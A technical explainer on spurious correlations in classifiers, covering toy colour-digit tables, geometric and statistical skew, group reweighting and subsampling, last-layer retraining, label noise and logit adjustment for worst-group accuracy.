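When digits share a colour, plain training strongly favours learning something about shape, because separating the digits within each colour raises training accuracy by 24.5 points in the many-to-one table and by 49 points in the many-to-many table. Classifying the conflicting groups correctly as well would add only 2 points. Even so, a network that has learned shape to separate digits within a colour might also use it to classify the conflicting groups.

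A classifier that has learned shape can still misclassify a digit whose colour is tied to other digits. Suppose each digit's score is the sum of a colour part and a shape part. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that this roughly holds on Waterbirds, where a network's score for a picture was close to the sum of its scores for the background alone and the bird alone. Suppose also that colour adds 5 points to every digit tied to it, and shape adds 3 points to the correct digit. In the many-to-one table, a red 0 scores 8 as a 0 and 5 as a 1, so the classifier gets it right. A blue 0 scores 3 as a 0 and 5 as a 2, so the classifier misclassifies it as a 2. Training on red 0s and 1s increases the shape part, which helps somewhat, but it doesn't reduce the colour part.

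Even that help may be missing if the network learns only the distinction it needs. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, tested this with photographs of automobiles, trucks, cats and dogs, each combined with a handwritten digit as the nuisance attribute. In training, the digit 1 appeared only with automobiles and cats. At test time every class appeared with every digit, and the network labelled 99.73% of the pictures with a 1 as automobile or cat. It labelled 99% of the dogs with a 1 as cats. The network had learned to tell animals from vehicles, which is enough to separate cats from automobiles, and it used the digit to choose between cat and dog.

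The network's overall accuracy was 49.2%, compared with 87.8% for a network trained on the photographs without digits. A network that worked like the colour-first classifier would score 50% if each digit went with two of the four classes. The correlation in Du's data was perfect, so the training data had no conflicting examples, and a few might have changed the result. The result should also depend on which labels share an attribute value. If cats and dogs had shared a digit, the network would have had to learn a finer distinction.

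In Liu and colleagues' experiments on coloured digits, the balanced accuracy of plain training was also not noticeably higher when 0 and 1 shared a colour than when every digit had its own.

### Why trained networks neglect the rare groups

The two imaginary classifiers get every conflicting image wrong, whereas real networks usually fit the few conflicting images they see in training and then fail on new ones. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that a network can easily overfit a handful of rare examples, so those examples do not stop it from relying on the attribute. This does not explain why the network relies on the attribute at all when shape predicts the label perfectly.

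Nam and colleagues' answer was that colour is easier to learn, but this can't be the whole explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network to predict the bird in Waterbirds and another to predict the background. When bird and background matched in 95% of the training images, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% for the bird and 77.4% for the background. With balanced training data, it was 91.9% and 93.2%. So each attribute lowered accuracy by a similar amount when the network was meant to ignore it, although both networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which may have made the birds easier to recognise.

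In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) looked for causes of failure that remain even in very easy tasks. They studied linear classifiers on tasks with two labels and a nuisance attribute with two values, where shape alone could separate the labels without error. They found two causes, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

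*Geometric skew* arises because a small sample contains few difficult cases. Thousands of aligned images will include some badly written ones that lie close to the boundary between the two digits, but ten conflicting images may include none.

An invented example with shape on a single line shows the effect. Let *s* measure how clearly an image shows its true digit, with *s* = 0 on the boundary. The least clear aligned image has *s* = 1, and the least clear conflicting image has *s* = 5. Colour supplies a second number, *a*, which is +2 if it matches the digit and −2 if it conflicts. The classifier gives each image the score *ws* + *ca* and is right when the score is positive. A *maximum-margin* classifier has the smallest weights, measured by *w*² + *c*², that give every training image a score of at least 1. The two least clear images determine these weights:

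$$w + 2c = 1, \qquad 5w - 2c = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = c = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Using shape alone would require *w* = 1, so *w*² + *c*² would be 1 instead of 2/9. The solution with the smaller sum gives a conflicting image the score (*s* − 2)/3. It classifies every training image correctly but misclassifies a new conflicting image with *s* between 0 and 2, even though its shape is on the correct side. Colour has in effect moved the boundary by 2, half the difference between 5 and 1. If the least clear images in both groups had been equally clear, the classifier would have ignored colour.

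In real digit images, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to separate the labels by shape grow with the number of training images. They suspect that larger samples include harder images, but they do not prove this. Let *r* be the size of the shape weights needed for the conflicting images alone, divided by the size needed for all the images. If the attribute takes the values +1 and −1, its weight in the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

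$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{colour}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

When *r* is 0.01, the colour weight is at least 0.8. Changing an image's colour from matching to conflicting then lowers its score by at least 1.6, enough to make a score of 1 negative. When *r* is close to 1, the upper bound on the colour weight is close to zero, so the classifier hardly uses colour. The result is less informative in between, since the lower bound guarantees nothing once *r* reaches 0.25. In an experiment with digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9, a maximum-margin classifier's accuracy on images whose colours all conflicted with the label fell progressively as the training correlation rose from none to perfect.

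Liu and colleagues found a related sign in neural networks. They define an image's margin as the score of its true label minus the highest other score. In the example above, a classifier using only shape would have a smallest margin of 5 in the conflicting group and 1 in the aligned group. But after standard training on coloured digits and on Waterbirds, the networks had larger margins in the common groups than in the rare ones.

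*Statistical skew* comes from the number of images, whatever their difficulty. Networks learn by gradient descent, which changes the weights in many small steps, each chosen to reduce the average loss. Suppose every image shows its digit equally clearly, colour matches the digit in a share *p* of the images, and both features have the same scale. At the start, all images have about the same loss, so the first steps change the colour weight by *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, times as much as the shape weight. If *p* is 97%, the colour weight changes 94% as much as the shape weight.

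A maximum-margin classifier would give colour no weight here, and gradient descent does approach that solution eventually. But the steps shrink as the loss shrinks, so the early push takes a very long time to wear off. For data without geometric skew, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that after training time *t* the contribution of colour relative to that of shape lies between two bounds, up to constant factors:

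$$\frac{1}{\ln t}\,\ln\frac{1+p}{1+\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{\ln t}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Both bounds are zero when *p* is 50%, and they grow with the correlation. The numerator of the upper bound is 2.9 at a correlation of 95% and 5.3 at 99.5%. Both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/ln *t*, so halving either one requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

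One experiment isolated statistical skew in neural networks by using two copies of a set of images, one with attribute values that matched the labels and one with values that conflicted with them. The matching copy was then repeated until it outnumbered the conflicting copy ten to one. Repetition adds no new images, so it can't create geometric skew. Networks trained on the repeated data still relied more on the attribute, for both handwritten digits and photographs of objects.

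The theorems cover only two labels and two attribute values, which is a one-to-one pattern. Extending their reasoning to the other patterns suggests comparing each rare cell with the common cells in its colour's column. A blue 0 shares its colour with 970 blue 2s in the one-to-one table and 980 in the many-to-one table. A red 1 in the one-to-many table shares its colour with only 485 red 0s, because the images of digit 0 are split between two colours. It should therefore be somewhat easier to learn than a blue 0 in the same table, which shares its colour with 960 blue 1s. Red 0s and red 1s are balanced in the many-to-one table. If red 0s outnumbered red 1s by ten to one, the skews could also act within the shared colour, and the classifier might get more red 1s wrong even though they are aligned.

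### Worst-group accuracy as the correlation strengthens

Kirichenko and colleagues measured how plain training deteriorates on the five-class coloured digits, where the pattern is one-to-one. They trained a small network for five passes over the data and ran each setting three times. The group sizes below assume that the dataset's 54,000 training images are split equally among the five classes.

| Images with their class's colour | Images per aligned group | Images per conflicting group | Plain training, worst-group accuracy | After refitting the last layer, worst-group accuracy |
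|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 2,160 | 2,160 | 94.5% | – |
| 80% | 8,640 | 540 | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 9,720 | 270 | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 10,260 | 135 | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 10,746 | 13.5 | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 10,800 | 0 | 0.0% | 77.3% |

The colour-only classifier would have a worst-group accuracy of zero in every row except the first, where colour carries no information. The network matches that prediction only when the correlation is 99.5% or higher, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' result at 99.5%. At 80%, the network gets at least 85% right in every group. The pattern of correlation therefore shows which groups are at risk, but how badly they do depends on how strong the correlation is.

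Worst-group accuracy also depends on the experiment. At a correlation of 90%, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* reported 7.8%, while Kirichenko and colleagues found 66.0%. Five passes over the data is a short training run, and statistical skew fades as training continues, so longer training might raise the zeros in the table, at least where the rare groups have some images.

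The last column tests whether the network had learned shape. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted only the final layer, using images without the correlation. In the two bottom rows, worst-group accuracy rose from zero to 80.4% and 77.3%, so the earlier layers must have carried information about shape that the original final layer did not use well.

Some of the recovered accuracy may come from general-purpose features rather than from what the network learned from the labels. In a control experiment, each image had one digit above another, with the lower digit determining the label and the upper one serving as the nuisance. A network trained only on upper digits still reached 92.5% accuracy on the lower ones after the same refitting, compared with 99% for a network that had seen both in training.

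Waterbirds gives more direct evidence, because the background can be removed without retraining the network. A network trained with no images in which bird and background conflicted had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary test pictures and 94% on the same birds against plain grey. So the network had learned to recognise the birds, but the background overrode this in the ordinary pictures.

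Recent work has added few measurements of plain training on the five-class digits. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, from 2026, takes its figures for plain training from earlier papers. Its own method reached 72.9% accuracy on the worst group and 88.4% on average.

No published study appears to measure worst-group accuracy for all four patterns under comparable conditions. Liu and colleagues report balanced accuracy on coloured digits for every pattern except many-to-many. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* compares one-to-one with many-to-many on the dog pictures of Lynch and colleagues, but it reports average accuracy. The predictions of zero worst-group accuracy for patterns other than one-to-one are therefore based on the toy calculations and on indirect evidence such as Du's experiment.

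## Reweighting the groups when the attribute is recorded

In the one-to-one toy table, the 970 red 0s count for 97 times as much in plain training as the 10 red 1s. If the colour of every training image is on record, the most direct correction is to give each group the same total weight. With *N* images in *G* groups, and *n* images in group *g*, each image in that group gets the weight

$$w_g = \frac{N}{G\,n_g}$$

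and training minimises the weighted average of the losses. The factor *N*/*G* only keeps the average weight at 1. The weights cancel the group sizes, so the weighted loss is the plain mean of the groups' average losses. This makes it the counterpart of group-balanced accuracy, not of worst-group accuracy, and one group can still end up far below the others.

*Resampling* leaves the loss unchanged and draws images for each training step with probabilities proportional to these weights, which gives the same steps on average as weighting the loss. *Subsampling* keeps every image of the smallest group, picks the same number at random from each other group and discards the rest. The weight is undefined for an empty group. If all the groups are the same size, every weight is 1 and the weighting changes nothing.

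### Weights for the four toy tables

In the weighted one-to-one table, each of the 16 cells counts as 250 images. Each row and column adds up to 1,000, so the expected count for each cell is also 250 and no cell is a tie. A colour-only classifier is right for 97% of the original images but only 25% of the weighted ones. Weighting evens out the other three tables in the same way. The values below are calculated from the toy counts.

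| Toy table | Weight of an aligned image | Weight of a conflicting image | Ratio | Images left after subsampling | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 0.26 | 25 | 97 | 160 | 213 |
| Many-to-one | 0.34 | 33.3 | 98 | 120 | 179 |
| One-to-many | 0.41 (digit 0), 0.21 (others) | 20 | 48.5 (digit 0), 96 (others) | 200 | 265 |
| Many-to-many | 0.51 | 25 | 49 | 160 | 314 |

The *effective sample size* in the last column is the number of equally weighted images that would estimate an average as precisely as the weighted images do, assuming that all images vary equally:

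$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{G^2}{\sum_g 1/n_g}$$

In the one-to-one table, the sum in the last denominator is 4/970 + 12/10, or 1.204, and 256 divided by 1.204 is 213. So 4,000 weighted images are worth about as much as 213 equally weighted ones. In all four tables, the equivalent number of equally weighted images is between 4% and 8% of the data.

Almost all of that denominator comes from the conflicting groups. Ten times as many aligned images would raise the effective sample size of the one-to-one table by less than one image, but ten more images in every conflicting group would raise it to 424. A budget for new data is therefore better spent on the rare groups.

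The differences between the patterns are less informative. The many-to-one table has the lowest value mainly because it has only 12 groups. Dividing by the number of groups gives 13.3, 14.9, 13.3 and 19.6 in the order of the table, which moves many-to-one up to second place. The many-to-many table has a high value both before and after this division because only half of its groups are rare. Like its advantage in balanced accuracy, this is little guide to the worst group, which has 10 images in every table.

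The effective sample size also does not account for what the images show. A red 1 can help a network learn the shape of a blue 1, and a 3 is easier to confuse with an 8 than with a 1, but neither fact affects the formula. The ratio of the weights does show how strongly training has to favour a rare image over an aligned one. The many-to-many table has about half the ratio of the one-to-one table, because its aligned images are spread over twice as many groups.

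### Why balancing the classes is not enough

A common shortcut is to weight each class by the inverse of its size, which requires no record of the attribute. In the toy tables, every digit has 1,000 images, so all the class weights are 1 and training is unchanged. In general, a class weight multiplies a whole row of the table by one number, so it doesn't change the proportions within the row.

MultiNLI is a real example of this. Its three classes are almost the same size, so their weights would all be within 0.3% of 1. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, measured a worst-group accuracy of 68.0% with class balancing and 67.6% with plain training, a difference well within the variation between runs.

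Class balancing has mixed effects on CelebA, where only 15% of people are blond. It raises blond men's share of the total weight from 0.9% to 2.9%, which helps them, but it also makes sex a more useful cue. In the original data, no rule based on sex alone beats always predicting dark hair, which is right 85% of the time. With balanced classes, predicting dark hair for men and blond hair for women is right for 71% of the weighted data, compared with 50% for a constant prediction. Class balancing still had higher worst-group accuracy than plain training in Idrissi's experiments, at 82.9% against 79.7%, though runs of each method varied by two to four points.

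### When the weights stop mattering

Weights can also lose their effect as training goes on. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each, and weighted the two classes in 17 ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, that number had no clear relation to the weights.

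On an average test image, 82% of the models trained with different group weights gave the same label. Among networks trained with the same group weights but different random starting points, the figure was 78%. The comparison is slightly uneven because each of the differently weighted models was a majority vote of nine networks, which smooths out chance differences. Even so, changing the group weights seems to have affected the labels about as little as changing the starting point.

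The experiment used class weights, but the explanation applies to group weights too. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, it can lower the loss further by making all its scores larger. Suppose the true label of an image leads by a margin *m*. For large margins, the loss on that image is close to *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>, and a weight *w* changes it to

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}$$

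A weight of 97 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 97, or about 4.6. That reduction is large when margins are around 5 but negligible once they reach 500. As margins grow without bound, the classifier approaches the maximum-margin solution, which depends only on the images closest to the boundary and not on the group weights.

In the previous section's invented example with shape and colour, group weights therefore have no effect in the limit. Colour still shifts the boundary by half the difference in clarity between the least clear images of the two groups, (5 − 1)/2, or 2. In Nagarajan's terms, weighting can counter statistical skew, which comes from the number of images, but not geometric skew.

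Subsampling can reduce geometric skew because it removes images. If the least clear of the ten remaining aligned images is at 4.5 instead of 1, the boundary shifts by only (5 − 4.5)/2, or 0.25. Idrissi and colleagues note more generally that subsampling is likely to remove some of the images that determine the maximum-margin classifier, which no set of positive weights can do.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove the result for linear classifiers and data that a linear classifier can separate without error. After *t* steps of gradient descent, the distance between the classifier's direction and the maximum-margin direction is at most, up to a constant factor,

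$$\frac{\ln n + D(p^*\,\|\,w) + M}{\gamma^* \ln t}$$

Here *n* is the number of images, *M* limits how extreme the weights are, and *γ*\* is the largest possible margin. *D*(*p*\*‖*w*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the weights *w* are from an ideal set *p*\* that favours images close to the boundary. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they affect how fast the classifier approaches the limit but not the limit.

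The result changes if no linear classifier can fit all the images. The classifier must then make some errors, and the weights help determine which. Xu and colleagues show that on the part of the data that can't be separated, the weights continue to determine the solution however long training lasts.

Anything that keeps the margins from growing, such as early stopping or L2 regularisation, which penalises large network parameters, should preserve some of the effect of the weights. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation restored part of this effect, while dropout, which switches off random units during training but does not limit the parameters, did not. They object that how much the weights matter then depends on the strength of the penalty, and that nobody knows how to set it to get the intended weighting.

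Networks probably don't often reach this limit in practice, because ln *t* grows slowly. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) trained just the final layer of networks for Waterbirds, CelebA and other benchmarks. After ten times the usual number of steps, the layer had still not converged to the maximum-margin solution. But when they trained whole networks with group weights or resampling, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments fell dramatically during training, so something else must reduce it before networks reach the limit.

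Memorisation is a likely explanation. Idrissi's group simulated a linear classifier with one reliable feature, one spurious feature that was easier to learn and 1,200 features of pure noise. With plain training, the classifier used the spurious feature for the common groups and the noise to memorise individual examples from the rare ones. Subsampling and group reweighting both made it use the reliable feature, but with reweighting, worst-group accuracy on test data declined again if training went on too long. When ten images carry a large weight, a network can lower its training loss substantially by memorising them, without learning anything that applies to other images.

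### How well simple balancing works

Despite these problems, simple balancing has done well on the usual benchmarks. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of training settings for each method and dataset, ran each combination five times and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. What they call group reweighting is resampling in the sense used above. They also tested Group DRO, the method of *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, which keeps moving weight towards the groups with the highest current loss. The figures below are worst-group accuracies, except in the last column, which gives the change in the mean without early stopping and with only a weak L2 penalty.

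| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean | Change with little regularisation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | −9.4 |
| Class reweighting | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% | −6.5 |
| Group reweighting | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | −12.0 |
| Group subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | −1.5 |
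| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | −10.3 |

The last column fits the theory well. With little regularisation, group reweighting falls to a mean of 66.4%, only 2.3 points above plain training under the same conditions, while subsampling stays at 77.3%. The best settings on Waterbirds are also consistent with the theory. Reweighting did best with a very strong L2 penalty and only three passes over the data, while subsampling did best with a hundredth of that penalty and about 175 passes.

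Subsampling achieved this with very little data. Based on the training counts, it keeps 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds and between 3% and 5% of CelebA and MultiNLI. A pass over the data took a median of 5 minutes, compared with 33 for group reweighting. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first. They add that its success may mean that the benchmarks are too easy or that reweighting makes poor use of the extra data.

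They also point out that resampling with early stopping is close to subsampling. In one pass over CelebA, for example, resampling draws from each group about 40,700 times, so each of the 1,387 blond men appears about 29 times on average, while more than half of the dark-haired women don't appear at all.

Plain training does surprisingly well in this table, reaching 79.7% on the worst group of CelebA, where other papers report between 41% and 47%. Much of the difference probably comes from the search over settings. When Idrissi's group chose the settings by average accuracy rather than worst-group accuracy, the mean worst-group accuracy of plain training fell by 15.6 points, about three times the gain from group reweighting. Recording the attribute for the validation images may therefore help more than recording it for the training images.

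On MultiNLI, however, Group DRO beat both forms of group balancing by more than 8 points. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that equal weights are too drastic when few examples contain the spurious cue. Hill's experiments also found that worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI declined as the groups approached equal size. Of the three datasets whose patterns we worked out earlier, only MultiNLI is many-to-one, but it also has the weakest correlation, so this is poor evidence that the many-to-one pattern caused these results.

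Effective sample size is a poor guide to difficulty on the benchmarks too. Calculated from the training counts, it is about 650 for Waterbirds, 20,200 for CelebA and 27,800 for MultiNLI, yet worst-group accuracy with group reweighting is highest on Waterbirds and lowest on MultiNLI.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of their coloured-digit networks, a method they call *deep feature reweighting*. They first trained each network on all the data in the ordinary way. They then discarded the last layer and fitted a new one on a small set with the same number of images from each group, keeping the earlier layers fixed. The new layer was a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many of its coefficients to zero. They repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the results.

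The balanced set normally comes from validation images, which were not used to train the network in the first stage. For CelebA, the smallest validation group has 182 images, so each fit uses 728. The paper also reports results for balanced sets drawn from the training images, and for a version that kept the conflicting groups out of the first stage and used them only to fit the last layer. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

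| Images used to refit the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain training) | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Training images | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| Training images, conflicting groups kept out of the first stage | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |
| Validation images | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

All three refits use balanced groups, so something else must cause the differences between them. On CelebA, refitting with 182 unseen blond men worked better than refitting with 1,387 that the network had already trained on. A memorised image probably gets features that make it look easier than a new image of the same kind, so the refitted layer learns too little from it. The improvement came with lower average accuracy (weighted by the training mix), which fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3%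 on CelebA.

Refitting more of the network on the same small set lowered worst-group accuracy. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained all the layers from scratch on balanced validation images, it was 35.6% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA. The earlier layers need the large, unbalanced training set to learn useful features.

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, found that refitting the last layer can help substantially even without balanced groups, although balanced groups still worked better when the imbalance was large. In one experiment, they split the training data in two, trained the network on one part and refitted the last layer on the other, balancing only the classes. This improved worst-group accuracy by up to 17% over class-balanced training on all the data. They called this gain a "free lunch" and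 could not explain it, because both parts had the same group imbalance.

In a study published in December 2025, Hill and co-authors, including LaBonte, looked for an explanation. Their first hypothesis was that gradient descent on unseen images leads the last layer to a maximum-margin classifier that treats the groups more fairly. The evidence counted against this, because convergence was slow and a group's smallest margin was a poor predictor of its test accuracy.

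Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of rare to common group sizes, setting it to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 separately for the first and second stages. They kept the amount of data in each stage constant and compared the results with plain training on the data from both stages combined. Refitting the last layer helped significantly only if the groups were better balanced in the second stage than in the first, and it did harm if they were less balanced.

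They trace the free lunch to two sources. LaBonte's second stage used Waterbirds images from the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, the comparison networks were class-balanced by resampling, which lowers worst-group accuracy on those datasets and so left more room for improvement.

The case is strongest for Waterbirds and CivilComments, where the correlation between worst-group accuracy after refitting and after plain training at the same ratio averaged above 0.9. For CelebA, the correlation was as low as 0.35 at one of the ratios, and each coefficient is based on only five ratios. Kirichenko's comparison of seen and unseen images also shows that balance isn't the only thing that matters.

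### Label errors, and weights for single images

Inverse-size weights also magnify the effect of wrong labels, which the toy tables don't show because all their labels are correct. Suppose 1% of the labels in the one-to-one table are wrong and the errors fall evenly on the other three digits. About 10 of the 970 red 0s then carry a wrong label, and about 3 of them end up in the group of red 1s, which has only 10 correctly labelled images. About a quarter of that group is now mislabelled, and each mislabelled image gets a weight of around 20. At an error rate of 3%, about half of the group would be mislabelled.

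In the Waterbirds experiments in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, randomly flipping 30% of the training labels reduced Group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 52.2%. Group DRO is probably more sensitive to label noise than fixed weights would be, because it adjusts its weights by the loss and mislabelled images have high losses.

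The paper's own method, from October 2026, gives each image a separate weight and needs recorded attributes only for validation images. It compares the training images of each class with validation images of the same class from the conflicting groups (or from a balanced mixture of groups, if label errors are expected throughout the data). An optimal transport calculation matches the two sets so that the total difference between matched images is as small as possible, and images that fit the validation set well get high weights. A land bird labelled as a waterbird looks unlike the real waterbirds in the validation set, so its weight is low. With 30% of the labels flipped, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 85.3%, down from 90.9%.

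A quarter of the labels in the two-class coloured digits are wrong by design, so a classifier that ignores colour can reach only about 75% accuracy. The method reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.5%, compared with 3.4% for plain training and 73.1% for Group DRO, which used the recorded colour of every training image. Because 20% of the images in each class are conflicting, exact balancing would give them a weight of 2.5 and aligned images 0.625. The method's average weights were 2.22 and 1.91 for the two conflicting groups and 0.68 and 0.78 for the aligned ones, so it came fairly close to balance without using the training colours.

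The paper also reports results for these digits without label errors and with fewer conflicting images. As the share of conflicting images fell from 20% to 1% of the training set, worst-group accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.1%. But 1% of 30,000 images still leaves about 150 in each conflicting group, over ten times as many as in the five-class digits at a correlation of 99.5%. The paper gives no results for inverse-size weights in this setting, so it is unclear how much the separate weights improve on them when the labels are clean.

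## Adjusting predictions by group priors

A plain network trained on the one-to-one toy table tends to classify an ambiguous red image as a 0, because 97% of the red training images are 0s. Reweighting weakens this tendency by changing how much each image counts. *Prior adjustment*, or logit correction, weights every image equally and instead corrects the classifier's scores using the group priors P(*y*, *a*), which are each group's share of the training images.

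### The best rule for balanced accuracy

Liu and colleagues derive the correction by asking which classifier would have the highest group-balanced accuracy. Let *c<sub>y</sub>*(*x*) be the probability that a classifier answers *y* when it gets image *x*. A group's accuracy is the average of *c<sub>y</sub>*(*x*) over the images in that group. By Bayes' rule, the images of a group have the distribution P(*y*, *a* | *x*) P(*x*) / P(*y*, *a*), so

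$$\text{GBA} = \frac{1}{KL}\int \sum_y c_y(x)\left[\sum_a \frac{P(y,a \mid x)}{P(y,a)}\right] P(x)\,dx$$

For each image, the values *c<sub>y</sub>*(*x*) add up to 1, which makes the sum over *y* a weighted average of the square brackets. A weighted average is highest when all the weight goes to the largest term. The best classifier therefore always answers with the label that has the largest bracket:

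$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_y \sum_a \frac{P(y,a \mid x)}{P(y,a)}$$

If the image plainly has one attribute value *a<sub>x</sub>*, such as red, the terms for all other values are zero. What remains is P(*y* | *x*) / P(*y*, *a<sub>x</sub>*). A network's probability for a label is proportional to the exponential of its score *f<sub>y</sub>*(*x*), so taking logarithms gives

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_y \left[f_y(x) - \ln P(y,a_x)\right]$$

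A group with no training images has a prior of zero and no finite logarithm, so the rule says nothing useful about missing combinations.

### A red 1, worked by hand

Suppose a plain network gets a red 1 from the one-to-one table and assigns a probability of 90% to the digit 0, 9% to 1, and 0.5% each to 2 and 3. The logarithms of these probabilities can serve as the scores.

| Digit | Plain probability | Score | Group prior | Log of the prior | Adjusted score | Adjusted probability |
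|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | −0.11 | 0.2425 | −1.42 | 1.31 | 8.5% |
| 1 | 9% | −2.41 | 0.0025 | −5.99 | **3.58** | **82.4%** |
| 2 | 0.5% | −5.30 | 0.0025 | −5.99 | 0.69 | 4.6% |
| 3 | 0.5% | −5.30 | 0.0025 | −5.99 | 0.69 | 4.6% |

Only 1% of red training images are 1s, so if the network gives a red image a 9% probability of being a 1, something in the shape must favour a 1. Dividing by the prior isolates this evidence and changes the prediction from 0 to 1.

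A colour-only classifier would give the same image 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, and the adjustment would turn that into a four-way tie. The adjustment removes the advantage of colour without adding any information about shape.

The adjustment also depends on the network's probabilities being roughly right. If an overconfident network's scores were three times as large, the lead of 0 over 1 would be 6.91 instead of 2.30, and the adjustment of 4.57 would no longer overturn it. Neural networks are often overconfident, so some methods first *calibrate* the probabilities, which means rescaling the scores until the probabilities match observed frequencies on held-out data. Others multiply the adjustment by a tuned factor *τ*. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) replaces the counts with a prior computed by averaging the trained model's predictions. On two image collections with many rare classes, this raised the accuracy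 of several existing methods by 0.2 to 1.7 points.

### Why training adds what prediction subtracts

The correction can also go into the training loss, and there it has the opposite sign:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \frac{e^{f_y(x) + \ln P(y,a_x)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f_{y'}(x) + \ln P(y',a_x)}}$$

Training pushes the scores in this formula, *f* + ln P(*y*, *a<sub>x</sub>*), towards ln P(*y* | *x*), up to a constant shared by all labels. So *f* ends up near ln P(*y* | *x*) − ln P(*y*, *a<sub>x</sub>*), the adjusted score from the previous calculation. Predictions at test time use *f* alone.

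Liu and colleagues write that they subtract more from a combination's score the rarer it is, which applies to the scores used in training. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so adding ln P lowers the score of a red 1 by 5.99 and that of a red 0 by only 1.42. The network has to learn a higher score for red 1s to compensate. At test time nothing is subtracted and the higher score remains, so the method does not penalize rare groups, though the description can sound as if it does.

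Subtracting after training requires the colour of every test image, while adding during training requires only the colours of the training images.

The idea comes from work on rare classes. In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) used class priors P(*y*) both ways, by subtraction after training and by addition in the loss. They trace the subtraction to statistical work on stratified samples from around 2001 and to earlier work on two-class problems. They tested both versions on variants of two photograph datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in which the most common class has 100 times as many images as the rarest. On CIFAR-10, the balanced error (averaged over classes, not groups) was 27.2% with plain training, 22.6% with subtraction and 22.3% with addition in the loss. On CIFAR-100, the errors were 61.6%, 58.2% and 56.1%. They expect the two versions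 to give the same result for a linear classifier, but a neural network can reach a different solution when the term is in the loss.

Class priors alone would do nothing for the toy tables, for the same reason that class weights did nothing.

### Margins for the four patterns

The adjusted loss has an equivalent form that shows how hard it pushes:

$$\text{loss} = \ln\left(1 + \sum_{y' \neq y} e^{\,f_{y'}(x) - f_y(x) + \ln \frac{P(y',a_x)}{P(y,a_x)}}\right)$$

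The last term in the exponent is an extra margin by which the true label's score must exceed that of label *y*′. It contains two priors from the same attribute column, so the total number of images and the size of the column cancel, and the margin depends only on the ratio of the two priors. For example, removing half of the red images of every digit would leave all the margins unchanged.

For the toy tables the margins are as follows.

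| Toy table | Rare digit against a digit tied to the colour | Between two digits tied to the same colour |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | ln 97 = 4.57 | – |
| Many-to-one | ln 98 = 4.58 | 0 |
| One-to-many | ln 48.5 = 3.88 (red, green); ln 96 = 4.56 (other colours) | – |
| Many-to-many | ln 49 = 3.89 | 0 |

In the many-to-one table, the adjustment treats a red 0 and a red 1 the same, as it should, because colour favours neither digit and the network has to separate them by shape. In the earlier example, where scores had a colour part and a shape part, a blue 0 scored 3 as a 0 and 5 as a 2, so the wrong digit led by two points. Subtracting 4.58 from that lead corrects the error, and the red 0s and 1s are still classified correctly.

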